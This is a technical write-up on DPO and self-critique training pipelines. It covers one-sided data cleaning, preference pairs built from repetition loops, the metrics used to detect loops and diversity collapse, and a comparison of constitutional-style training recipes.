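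The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both trained the same model, and even the low-quality chosen answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* doubled its win rate from 12.7%. Chosen quality had a large effect on AlpacaEval 2, but scores on the other four benchmarks changed by only 0.9 to 6.1 points. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters until it reaches the level of the model in training. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, the average score rose only to 59.3. Performance also improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

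In self-critique, a mediocre revision can be useful in a preference pair if it is reliably better than the draft. The supervised stage needs better revisions because it trains the model to copy them. A project with limited time should therefore clean its supervised fine-tuning data most carefully.

DPO can make a model worse even when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. This happened to Tülu when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both answers became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO suppresses good behaviour when it lowers the probability of rejected answers that are much better than the model's own.

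### Why both answers need the same cleaning

DPO also learns from differences unrelated to quality. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 times per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
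| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

When the chosen answers consistently had one more heading than the rejected ones, the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading, although no training answer had more than three. Its use of headings barely changed when both answers had the same number. If emojis behave like headings, an average of three in the chosen answers and two in the rejected ones could be much more dangerous than three in both.

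*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives a formula that predicts the direction of this effect. Let π_w be the distribution of the chosen answers and π_l that of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected answers. If it is equally common in both, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1 and has no effect.

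Suppose 40% of a model's answers, both chosen and rejected, contain emojis, and cleaning reduces this to 1%. The last column gives the odds of an emoji in the chosen answers divided by the odds in the rejected ones.

| Answers cleaned | Chosen with emojis | Rejected with emojis | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Chosen only | 1% | 40% | 0.015 |
| Rejected only | 40% | 1% | 66 |

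Cleaning only the rejected answers would train the model to use emojis. Cleaning only the chosen ones would discourage emojis, but it would also give DPO an easy way to tell the answers apart. If emojis alone produce a margin of 3, the pair's weight in the gradient is only about 0.05, so the model learns little from the pair about which answer is safer. The model may also learn to prefer whatever else GPT-4o-mini's editing introduced.

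The exponent also amplifies small biases that remain after filtering. With β = 0.1, it turns an odds ratio of 1.2 into about 6. As in the earlier examples, the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

Zhang avoided the problem by cleaning both answers in every pair. Projects that pair a revision with its draft could easily make this mistake, because the revision is the obvious text to clean and the draft may be left as the model wrote it. Counting emojis, sign-offs and words separately in the chosen and rejected answers would reveal the mismatch before training.

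One-sided cleaning creates a contrast between chosen and rejected answers by accident, but developers sometimes create one deliberately to teach the model a difference in style. After its main DPO stage, the Ling Team trained on pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting, and computed the loss only on the formatting. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to read text from images, kept degenerate outputs such as loops, but only as rejected answers.

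### What cleaning costs

An edited answer is no longer on-policy data, but deleting a loop of repeated sign-offs leaves the text before it unchanged, so most of the answer keeps its original probability. The largest change is at the end, where the cleaned answer stops but the model would have added another sign-off.

In supervised fine-tuning, that change is useful because it gives the model an example of stopping, provided the training script adds the end-of-text token and includes it in the loss. In DPO, both cleaned answers stop early. Training favours stopping in the preferred answer and discourages it in the rejected one, so the two effects partly cancel, as they do for any shared ending. The second cleaning pass may therefore keep loops out of the data without teaching the model much about when to stop, though nobody has tested this.

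Deleting unfinished sentences may also teach the model to stop before it has finished. If an answer hit the length limit halfway through its explanation, the cleaned text ends at a full stop, but the explanation is still incomplete. Discarding these answers, or regenerating them with a higher limit, would avoid this.

Leaving faults in the data to keep it on-policy is probably worse than fixing them. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, on-policy data helped but did not make up for poor chosen answers. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers were on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

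A language model that cleans text can also add its own style. GPT-4o-mini was allowed to repair punctuation and merge repeated sentences. If it rewrote more than that, its phrasing would be in thousands of training examples, and Llama would learn GPT-4o-mini's style in place of some of its own. Comparing each response with its cleaned version would show how many words are new, and running the same refusal classifier on both would show whether any refusals changed. The rule-based version that Zhang planned is worth running because a script that only deletes emojis and repeated sentences adds no words.

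Filtering can also remove the examples that are most useful for training. For some of Llama 3's coding data, Meta kept only answers that earlier versions of the model had marked as both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had disproportionately removed answers to difficult prompts. Meta recovered the lost performance by revising some of the most difficult examples until they passed the filter. A self-critique project could similarly lose its hardest red-teaming prompts if those produce the messiest revisions.

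## Using preference pairs to train repetition away

Deleting a looping answer stops the model from copying it, but leaves DPO without an example of looping to train against. A project can instead keep the loop as the rejected answer in a preference pair, with a clean answer to the same prompt as the chosen one. DPO then lowers the loop's probability directly.

A short program can find repeated text, so preference labels for repetition don't depend on a model's judgment, which can be very poor. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, asked their own 29-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 to label preferences. The labels matched those of human annotators about half the time, which is no better than guessing. When they asked a model to improve its own answers, annotators judged only about half of the rewrites better. They had more success with repetition, which they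 labelled by counting repeated text.

### What should differ between the two answers

In an invented preference pair, both answers decline to help with shoplifting and close with "Have a great day!" The chosen answer stops there, while the rejected one repeats the line 16 more times. The answers are identical through the first goodbye, so DPO gets no training signal from that part. After it, the chosen answer has the end-of-text token and the rejected one has another goodbye, so the model can't learn anything about tone or content from this pair.

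The model can still learn about length, because a loop is always longer than the same text without it. In a set of pairs from a model that writes one byte at a time, the median chosen answer had 634 bytes and the median rejected answer had 4,918. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every byte by 0.001. For a pair with these lengths, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 0.63 and that of the rejected answer by 4.92. With β = 0.1, the margin grows by 0.43 and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about loops.

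Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, who built these pairs, therefore divided each implicit reward by the answer's length:

$$\hat r_{\text{norm}}(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\bigl[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

A uniform fall in probability now costs both answers the same, and the margin stays where it was. Their full loss also asks the chosen answer to lead by a fixed amount γ and includes a length-averaged SFT term:

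$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\bigl(\hat r_{\text{norm}}(y_w)-\hat r_{\text{norm}}(y_l)-\gamma\bigr)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

They used β = 2, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2.

When the two answers share an opening and the chosen one is shorter, dividing by length makes training raise the probability of that opening. At the median lengths, each shared byte has a weight of 1/634 in the chosen answer and 1/4,918 in the rejected one, so about 87% of the upward push remains after the downward push from the rejected answer is subtracted. Like an SFT term, this protects a good opening but also reinforces any fault in it. The researchers didn't measure this effect, but it follows from the formula.

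### Two studies in which repetition fell sharply

Kutalev and Markoff searched their archive for prompts that had made their models repeat themselves. They counted an answer as repetitive if a string of more than 20 characters occurred at least seven times, or if one of more than 100 characters occurred at least twice in a row. They used a separate category, "cycle", for repetition that continued until the context was full. For the same prompts, they generated answers without these faults and used them as the chosen answers in about 40,000 preference pairs.

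They then kept only pairs in which both answers looked like the current model's own writing. To pass, an answer's perplexity had to be below the level that 95% of the model's own answers stay under. About 7,000 pairs passed for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 for the 29-billion-parameter one. Such a filter lets loops through, which is useful here. Keeping rejected answers that the model finds likely should also limit the squeezing effect, though the researchers didn't train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison.

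| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Cycles became about five times rarer in the smaller model and four times rarer in the larger one. Other repetition fell less, especially in the 29B model. The tests used prompts on which these models tend to repeat themselves, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The researchers chose training settings that did not lower scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K, but they don't report those scores for the repaired models.

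Wang and colleagues worked on the banking-code software whose loops could stretch a 28-minute job to 160 minutes. To keep the model from just memorising the original failures, they first wrote variants of the inputs that had caused loops and checked that the variants also caused loops. They used the correct output as the chosen answer and made the rejected answers by repeating a line or statement 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

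| Task | Test cases | Repetition before | Repetition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Lists of method calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Diagram code | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The last two falls are too large to be chance, but the final rates are uncertain. One failure in 25 cases is 4%, so a single run can't produce a rate of 2%, and the paper doesn't explain the figure. Zero failures in 30 cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Training on rejected answers with only two copies left rates of 5% to 8%, compared with 0% to 2% for eight or more copies, but on test sets this small that is a difference of one or two cases.

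The printed example for method calls has nearly the ideal contrast, because both lists share their first four lines before the chosen one moves on and the rejected one repeats the fourth. The other examples differ in more than repetition. The rejected business rules go into much more detail than the chosen ones before they start to repeat, and the two diagrams describe the process differently. A model could avoid loops in those tasks by leaving out detail. Wang and colleagues report no test of the trained models' other abilities, so their results would not show any such loss.

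### A model that looped less and calculated worse

Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B, which normally reads and writes word pieces, into a model that handles one byte at a time. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the converted model makes more predictions per sentence and has more chances to fall into a loop. By one broad measure, 46% of its answers contained some repetition.

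To expose the faults, the researchers switched off the software that interrupts loops and sampled 61,600 answers, four per prompt. They called an answer bad if it hit the length limit, had a repetition score of at least 0.10 or repeated at least two whole sentences. By this stricter test, 11.9% were bad. A clean answer had to stop by itself, repeat almost nothing and follow a style guide. For each pair, they took the clean answer with the best style score and the bad answer with the most repetition.

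They trained in three rounds. Before DPO in the second round, they fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct answers.

| Stage | Bad answers | GSM8K, 300 problems | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 11.9% | 97.7% | – |
| DPO alone, 4,460 pairs | 7.7% | 80.7% | 136 characters |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on 7,004 pairs | – | 92.7% | 210 characters |
| Third round | 0.2% | – | 28 characters |

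The first round removed about a third of the bad answers, but the model got about 51 more maths problems wrong. Its mean output length also rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, although the chosen answers were much shorter than the rejected ones. The researchers don't explain this. The maths test used greedy decoding, while the 61,600 answers came from random sampling. If more of the greedy answers ran to the length limit, the mean length would rise and the score would fall, but the paper doesn't report how many did in this run.

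The third round almost eliminated bad answers, largely because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The researchers blame their pairing rule, which by then chose the shortest clean answer. Short answers tended to contain no reasoning, so DPO trained the model to skip it. They later required the chosen answer's reasoning to be at least a quarter as long as the rejected answer's and in the same language, and they matched the two answers' total lengths as closely as possible.

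A run on only 218 pairs made repetition worse. After 28 training steps, the model ranked just 37.5% of the pairs correctly, so it had hardly learned the preference. Another run, on 169 pairs, didn't help either. Both runs targeted repetition after very long prompts, where ordinary fine-tuning seemed to work better. Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples with long prompts reduced the repetition rate on one Chinese task from 20% to zero. That evidence is also thin, because if the test used ten samples, the minimum the researchers recommend, a model with a true rate of 20% would still show no repetition 11% of the time.

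### Why the results differ

The number of pairs is the most obvious difference between the runs that reduced repetition and the 218-pair run that increased it. Kutalev and Markoff used 6,000 to 7,000 pairs, and the byte model's larger runs used 4,460 and 7,004. But nobody varied the number while holding the task and training settings fixed, so these studies don't establish a minimum.

Length alone can't explain the damage to the byte model's maths. Kutalev and Markoff's rejected answers must also have often been much longer than the chosen ones, since some filled the whole context. They chose their settings by benchmark score, which probably protected their models. The byte model was also unusual because it had just learned a new way to write.

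Fine-tuning on clean answers before DPO is the most promising explanation for the recovery to 92.7%, because it gives the model more practice at the behaviour that DPO then trains it to prefer. The second round also had more pairs, though, so the order of training may not explain the whole recovery. The apparent contrast between Wang and colleagues' success and the byte model's failure could partly be due to differences in testing, since only one of the two projects checked whether the model could still do something else.

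### Applying the loss only where the answers differ

According to *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team added a format-only DPO stage because the model still organised some answers badly and ignored formatting instructions. The stage removed unwanted contrasts by masking the shared reasoning in the loss, which kept DPO from making sound reasoning less likely just because it appeared in a rejected answer.

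Scores rose on all seven benchmarks the team reports for this stage. The largest gain was on Chinese university entrance questions, from 57.1% to 63.7%, while a standard maths test rose only from 80.2% to 80.6%. These benchmarks have strict format requirements, so the gains mostly show that the model lost fewer marks for presentation. The report has no comparison with an unmasked loss on the same pairs.

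The team also tried to control length throughout DPO. The answers got shorter, but the model did worse than with ordinary DPO, particularly on maths and code, where the team suspects that hard problems need long solutions. This is a good reason not to treat loops as a problem of length.

Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) limits the loss to a single token position. *Antislop* (2025) defines each training example as an unfinished answer with one rejected next token, the first token of an unwanted phrase. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts this method to loops. The company's program looks for a section that occurs at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, then rejects the token that starts the first repeat. Up to 20 plausible alternatives at the same position become the chosen tokens.

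On difficult maths and coding prompts, the loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose in both models. These are the developer's own results, and they concern reasoning models without self-critique. The token that most often started a loop was "the", so the company had to balance the examples to avoid suppressing ordinary words. Training for too long often created new loops.

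### Deleting a loop or keeping it as a rejected answer

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes the setting closest to a critique pipeline. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them. The best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, but if an answer looped, it became the rejected one whatever its score. The share of looping answers was 14.98% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated phrases then reduced it to 0.36%. The company didn't train a version with the loops deleted, so it is unknown how much of the drop after DPO came from using them as rejected answers.

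The same rule could be dangerous in safety training. Suppose a model gives two answers to a request for a forged prescription. One refuses but ends in a loop of goodbyes, and the other gives clear instructions. If the rule automatically marks the looping answer as rejected, DPO trains the model to help with the forgery. With six candidates, there will often be a clean refusal to choose, but the Llama pipeline in Zhang's Constitutional AI experiment sampled only two.

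Pairing a looping refusal with the same refusal cut off after its first goodbye avoids this problem, because both answers refuse. The end-of-text token then has to stay in the loss, because it is the only token in the chosen answer that the rejected one doesn't share. Meta's practice of masking special tokens would remove it and leave DPO with no token whose probability it could raise. These pairs also belong in a separate stage, as in Ling's format training, because mixing them with the safety pairs would teach the model to use repetition as a shortcut for telling good answers from bad.

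Deletion has none of these risks, and it is the right choice for supervised fine-tuning. But a model can loop without ever having trained on a loop, so training on clean data may not stop the looping. Liquid AI's model looped in 15.74% of answers before supervised fine-tuning and still looped in 14.98% after it.

A small project may not produce enough looping responses to use as rejected answers. If 2% of the roughly 22,000 responses in Zhang's follow-up had looped, that would have given 440 pairs, only about twice as many as in the byte model's failed run. Liquid AI solved this problem for FTPO by sampling responses at low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops until it had 20,000 pairs.

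## Measuring collapse before and during training

A loop rate depends on how the program detects loops and how the model generates its answers, so Liquid AI's 1.4% and the byte model's 0.2% are not comparable. A project can still compare its own checkpoints if it keeps the detection and generation methods the same. The project needs more than one measure, because each detects only some kinds of collapse.

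| Measure | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-gram rate | One answer | Repetition loops |
| Distinct-n | One answer, or many pooled | Loops, or diversity loss in wording |
| Tail-loop rate | The ends of answers | Repetition loops |
| Share of outputs that hit the length limit | Why each output stopped | Loops that never end |
| Similarity between samples | Several answers to one prompt | Diversity loss within a prompt |
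| Similarity between prompts | Answers to different prompts | One reply used everywhere |
| Token entropy | The model's predictions | Growing certainty, which may precede loops or diversity loss |
| Log-probability of chosen answers | Preference pairs | Likelihood displacement |

### Counting repetition inside one answer

An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring tokens, and a bigram is a sequence of two. The repeated n-gram rate, or rep-n, extends the rep-2 score to any length. It is the share of a text's n-grams that repeat earlier ones. If a text contains "Have a great day !" twice and nothing else, it has nine bigrams, counting the exclamation mark as a token. Five are distinct, so the rate is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. A third copy raises it to 0.64. Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total, which for a single text equals one minus rep-n.

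The repeated-bigram rate is lower when a real answer comes before the repeated sign-off. If the answer is 60 words long and repeats no bigram, two copies of the sign-off give a rate of only 0.06, and twenty copies give 0.59. A coverage measure, which is the share of an output taken up by a single recurring n-gram, is easier to interpret. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) uses one to study models that have been shrunk by removing parts. With twenty copies, the sign-off makes up 100 of 160 tokens, or 63%. The same method finds where the loop begins, which would show whether a model like Zhang's always starts looping at its first goodbye.

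Exact counts work less well when the wording changes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) collects several failures, including one in which a model keeps repeating the same sentence in different words. The paper's score combines bigrams, trigrams and four-grams, so it covers several lengths of repetition but still depends on matching words.

Zhang's evaluation programs for the 2026 follow-up include a tail-loop rate, the share of responses whose last sentence or last four words also appear earlier in the same response. The rate counts a response with one extra goodbye the same as one with fifty, and it also counts a harmless answer that happens to end on a phrase it used before. The share of outputs that hit the length limit helps to separate these cases, although long, sensible answers can hit a low limit too. *LoopGuard* (2026) therefore flags a loop only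 if the output has low diversity, compresses unusually well and runs close to a limit of 2,500 tokens. This rule would miss a loop that stops by itself after ten goodbyes.

Compression can detect repetition because programs such as zlib store repeated text very compactly. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, count an answer as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters shrink by a factor of more than ten. Answers shorter than 10,000 characters never count. With a limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 2,500 characters, the test would miss every looping answer, so a chat project needs a much shorter window.

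Length can also distort these measures, because long texts reuse more words and DPO often makes answers longer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping, and all three mostly tracked length. An apparent 29-fold fall in looping after fine-tuning came from length alone. Dividing by length did not solve the problem, but a comparison designed to hold length constant did. For sign-offs, a project could score only the last 100 words of each answer, where these loops occur.

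### When every answer ends the same way once

Suppose 100 answers give different advice and each ends with a single "Have a great day !". The repeated-bigram rate can still be zero, because no answer has to repeat a bigram within itself. The tail-loop rate and the share of outputs at the limit don't rise either.

Pooling the answers helps only a little. Suppose there are 100 answers of 50 bigrams each, and five bigrams in each answer belong to the sign-off, counting the one that joins it to the previous full stop. If all the other bigrams were different, the pooled set would have 4,505 distinct bigrams out of 5,000, a repeated rate of 0.10. Common pairs such as "of the" could easily add more than that to the rate. The share of answers with the most common last sentence, by contrast, is 100%.

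To count templates whose wording varies, *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) takes the first sentences of 500 texts from each model, replaces names and numbers with placeholders, and finds the most common resulting skeleton. One Llama-based role-play model had a higher share of unique openings than Qwen3-4B (73.5% against 57.4%), but its most common skeleton was also more frequent (20.5% against 13.6%). A project that applies this method to last sentences should therefore record both measures.

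*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method, which replaces each word with its part of speech and counts recurring patterns. "Feel free to ask questions" and "Feel free to send inquiries" then count as the same template.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used a language model to judge whether each response ended with a formulaic offer or sign-off. Of the 25 measures on which they compared 18 models, this one separated the models most clearly. In two open training pipelines, many such conventions became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, and differences between the models' closings had grown further by the end of reinforcement learning. This fits the suspicion that Zhang's model learned its sign-offs from revisions, although neither pipeline trained on self-critiques.

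Their distance measure is the share of answer pairs with different labels, so if a fraction p of answers has a sign-off, the distance is about 2p(1 − p). This is roughly 0.10 whether 5% or 95% of answers have one, so the measure can't distinguish rare sign-offs from near-universal ones. A project should record p itself. It should also count how often each exact sentence appears, because the label doesn't distinguish one stock ending from twenty different ones.

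### Similarity between samples and between prompts

To compare whole answers, researchers usually turn each one into a list of numbers with an embedding model and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. When the answers are all samples from one prompt, this measures variety within that prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts can reveal a reply that the model gives everywhere, like the stock reassurance that Bai and colleagues saw.

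In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model family. The table gives the change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
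| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions ended at similar levels but lost their variety at different stages. Testing only the finished model would have hidden this.

On creative writing prompts, the Think version's stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. Its length-adjusted score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding-based diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram score alone would have wrongly suggested that the stories had become more diverse.

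Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi Score, which estimates how many different answers a sample effectively contains. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16. Twelve copies of one answer and four of an unrelated one score about 1.75. Across their tasks, the average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer kinds of wrong answer. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a coding test. Harmlessness training should also make harmful answers rarer, so a self-critique project should compare refusals with other refusals to avoid mistaking this intended change for collapse.

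Embedding similarity doesn't capture form well, so it can't replace a count of endings. Qiu and colleagues collected human ratings for 90 pairs of responses, and embedding similarity correlated moderately with rated similarity in meaning (0.42) but weakly, and not significantly, with rated similarity in form (0.14).

Absolute similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from many models, and the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt already share a topic and a format. Even among same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

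The original pairs still passed that mark two to three times as often, so accounting for the objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. A team that measures its starting model on the same prompts avoids much of the dispute, because it only needs to know whether similarity has risen.

For some tasks, counting unique answers is enough to measure collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model for a random persona 10,000 times and divided the number of unique names, cities or jobs by the number of valid answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time.

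### Why the training curves can look healthy

DPO's loss, margin and accuracy depend on how probable the given chosen and rejected answers are, not on what the model would write by itself.

Suppose both answers in a pair end after one goodbye, and training lowers the probability of stopping there from 50% to 1%. The log-probability of the end-of-text token falls by 3.9 in both answers. The two changes cancel in the margin, so the loss and accuracy stay the same, but the model now almost always adds another goodbye.

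The log-probability of the chosen answer includes this fall, but a gain of four or more elsewhere in the answer would hide it. Logging the end-of-text token's probability separately would reveal the problem and add almost no overhead, because the training program already computes this value.

Average entropy can hide the same fault. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the software that Zhang used, defines the logged entropy as the average over all tokens that count towards the loss. If a 300-token answer has an average entropy of 1.20 and the model becomes completely certain of 15 typical tokens, the average falls only to 1.14. The fall in Zhang's 2026 run was about the same size, so it doesn't rule out near-certainty at the end of answers. Plotting entropy by position in the model's own outputs would be more useful.

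Accuracy can start below one half because the software counts ties as errors, and every pair is a tie while the model and its reference are identical. Many runs start with a tiny learning rate, so ties can persist for several steps if rounding removes the small updates. If a log averages ten steps, and the first four have only ties while the other six average 0.53, the logged value is 0.32. This is close to Zhang's first reading of 0.316, even though the model in this example never ranked pairs worse than chance.

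To detect displacement, a project can divide the chosen reward by β, which gives the change in log-probability since the start of the run. The raw log-probabilities are harder to read. In Zhang's run, they stayed between about −166 and −169, although the reward corresponded to a gain of almost 5. This was probably because each logged average covered different pairs. Scoring the same few hundred held-out pairs every time removes this noise. Mouiche and Bahi also track the probability of unrelated answers and of the model's most likely tokens, which shows where the lost probability goes.

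Over repeated rounds of training, the reward can understate how much log-probability an answer has lost. By default, Hugging Face's software uses the model at the start of each run as the reference, so the reward returns to zero every round. If a good answer loses 5 units of log-probability in each of three rounds, each log shows a loss of 5 and none shows the total of 15. Scoring one fixed set of answers under the original model and every later one gives the total.

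A rising log-probability can also be a bad sign, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Luo and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes maths solutions and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each token. When the small model began repeating itself, both models gave its outputs much higher probabilities.

The change was also sudden. Within about 30 steps, the share of outputs at the length limit rose towards 100%, and the share with extreme repetition rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%. Lanchantin and colleagues tested every 50 steps to choose a checkpoint, but Zhang's whole DPO run had only 39 steps, so that interval would have produced no test during the run. Short runs need a test every five or ten steps.

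### What to check at each stage

The first two checks in this plan need only a script, and the other two need new text from the model.

| When | What to measure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions, before SFT | Most common endings, repeated bigrams, outputs at the limit | Seconds or minutes for 10,000 texts |
| Samples, before judging | The same, plus pairs with identical endings | The same |
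| Checkpoints in SFT and DPO | Loop rate on 500 prompts over three turns | Up to 3 million tokens per checkpoint |
| Between rounds | Similarity and endings for 100 fixed prompts, 16 samples each | 1,600 answers, plus embeddings |

The revision check should run before and after cleaning. The generating program should save the reason each output stopped, because the text alone doesn't always show whether it hit the length limit. A high share of pairs with identical endings is a reason to re-examine the revisions instead of paying for labels.

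Checkpoint tests need a long output limit, such as 2,048 tokens, to show whether a second goodbye turns into an endless loop. The figure of 3 million tokens assumes that every answer in all three turns reaches this limit. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on one modern processor, generating them would take about ten minutes, though a healthy model would finish much sooner.

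Testing over several turns matters because a sign-off in the first answer can trigger repetition in the second. A useful control is to run the second turn twice, once after the model's own first answer and once after a clean answer from the starting model. If loops appear only after the model's own answer, earlier sign-offs are probably the trigger.

Decoding settings can change measured collapse as much as training does. Greedy decoding often produces repetition. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites an older experiment in which 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in it. Ordinary sampling can also encourage repetition, because many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out that this can make a near-certain continuation certain.

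Top-p sampling at 0.95, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the token that starts another goodbye has a probability of 96% each time, it is the only token kept, and the model can never stop. Without the cut-off, the chance of 20 more goodbyes in a row would be 44%. A project should therefore test with greedy decoding and with the settings its users will have, and keep both unchanged between checkpoints.

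Repetition penalties, which make recently used tokens less likely, should be off during these tests because they can hide a fault in the model. They can also make the model perform worse. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a penalty stopped the loops but lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 9.7 percentage points, apparently because some of the repetition was part of its reasoning.

### Setting a threshold from the starting model

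No single repetition score separates healthy from collapsed training for every model. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, about half of the smallest model's training outputs hit the limit even while training was going well, so a fixed alarm at 20% would have gone off immediately.

A team can instead run the starting model on its test prompts, find the score that only 1% of outputs exceed, and count how many outputs exceed it at each checkpoint. With 500 prompts, the expected count is five if nothing has changed. A count of twelve or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so an alarm set at twelve would have at most about a 5% chance of any false alarm over ten checkpoints. Setting the 1% cut-off reliably takes several thousand outputs from the starting model, because 500 outputs would give only about five examples above it.

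False alarms matter most when loops are rare. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* describes one detector that predicts loops from a model's internal activity. It caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, but also flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs. If 2% of answers loop, about 95% of its alarms would be false at the midpoints of those ranges. A checkpoint test doesn't need early warning, since it can let every answer run to the limit and count the loops afterwards.

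The baseline model determines which faults the threshold can reveal. For a pipeline like Zhang's, the baseline should be the model before any training on revisions. If it is the model after that stage, its sign-offs already count as normal. Comparing each round's model only with the previous one causes a similar problem, because the share of stock endings could rise by two percentage points every round without triggering an alarm.

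## Design choices in self-critique pipelines that stayed stable

Few projects run checks like these. Two pipelines close in scale to Zhang's 2025 run produced models that their developers considered usable. One is Hugging Face's recipe for Mistral 7B. The other is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which used written principles to give three small models eleven personalities. Neither team describes repetition loops or reports counting them, so "stable" here means only that the developers did not mention such a fault.

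### Three recipes side by side

Hugging Face always labelled the revision as better than the draft, without using a judge, and mixed in a lot of ordinary data. The supervised stage, documented in *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai*, combined the revisions with UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations that tends to produce helpful models. The DPO stage added general preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

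Maiya and colleagues call their method a variation on Constitutional AI, but it has no critique or revision step. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each personality. The constitution for the humorous personality, for example, includes a willingness to tease people gently. An outside model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character with the constitution in its system prompt, and its responses became the chosen answers. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its responses became the rejected answers.

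After DPO on these pairs, the model generated its own data for a round of supervised fine-tuning. It answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. This stage makes the method relevant to self-critique because a small model trains on about eight million tokens of its own writing.

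| | Zhang, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2024 | Maiya and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned on Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B, base version | Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B |
| Critic | The model itself | Mistral 7B Instruct | None |
| Chosen answer | One of two fresh samples | Revision | GLM 4.5 Air's answer in character |
| Rejected answer | The other sample | Draft | The model's ordinary answer |
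| Judge | GPT-4o | None | None |
| Other data | None reported after Alpaca-GPT4 | UltraChat and UltraFeedback | General prompts from the LIMA dataset |
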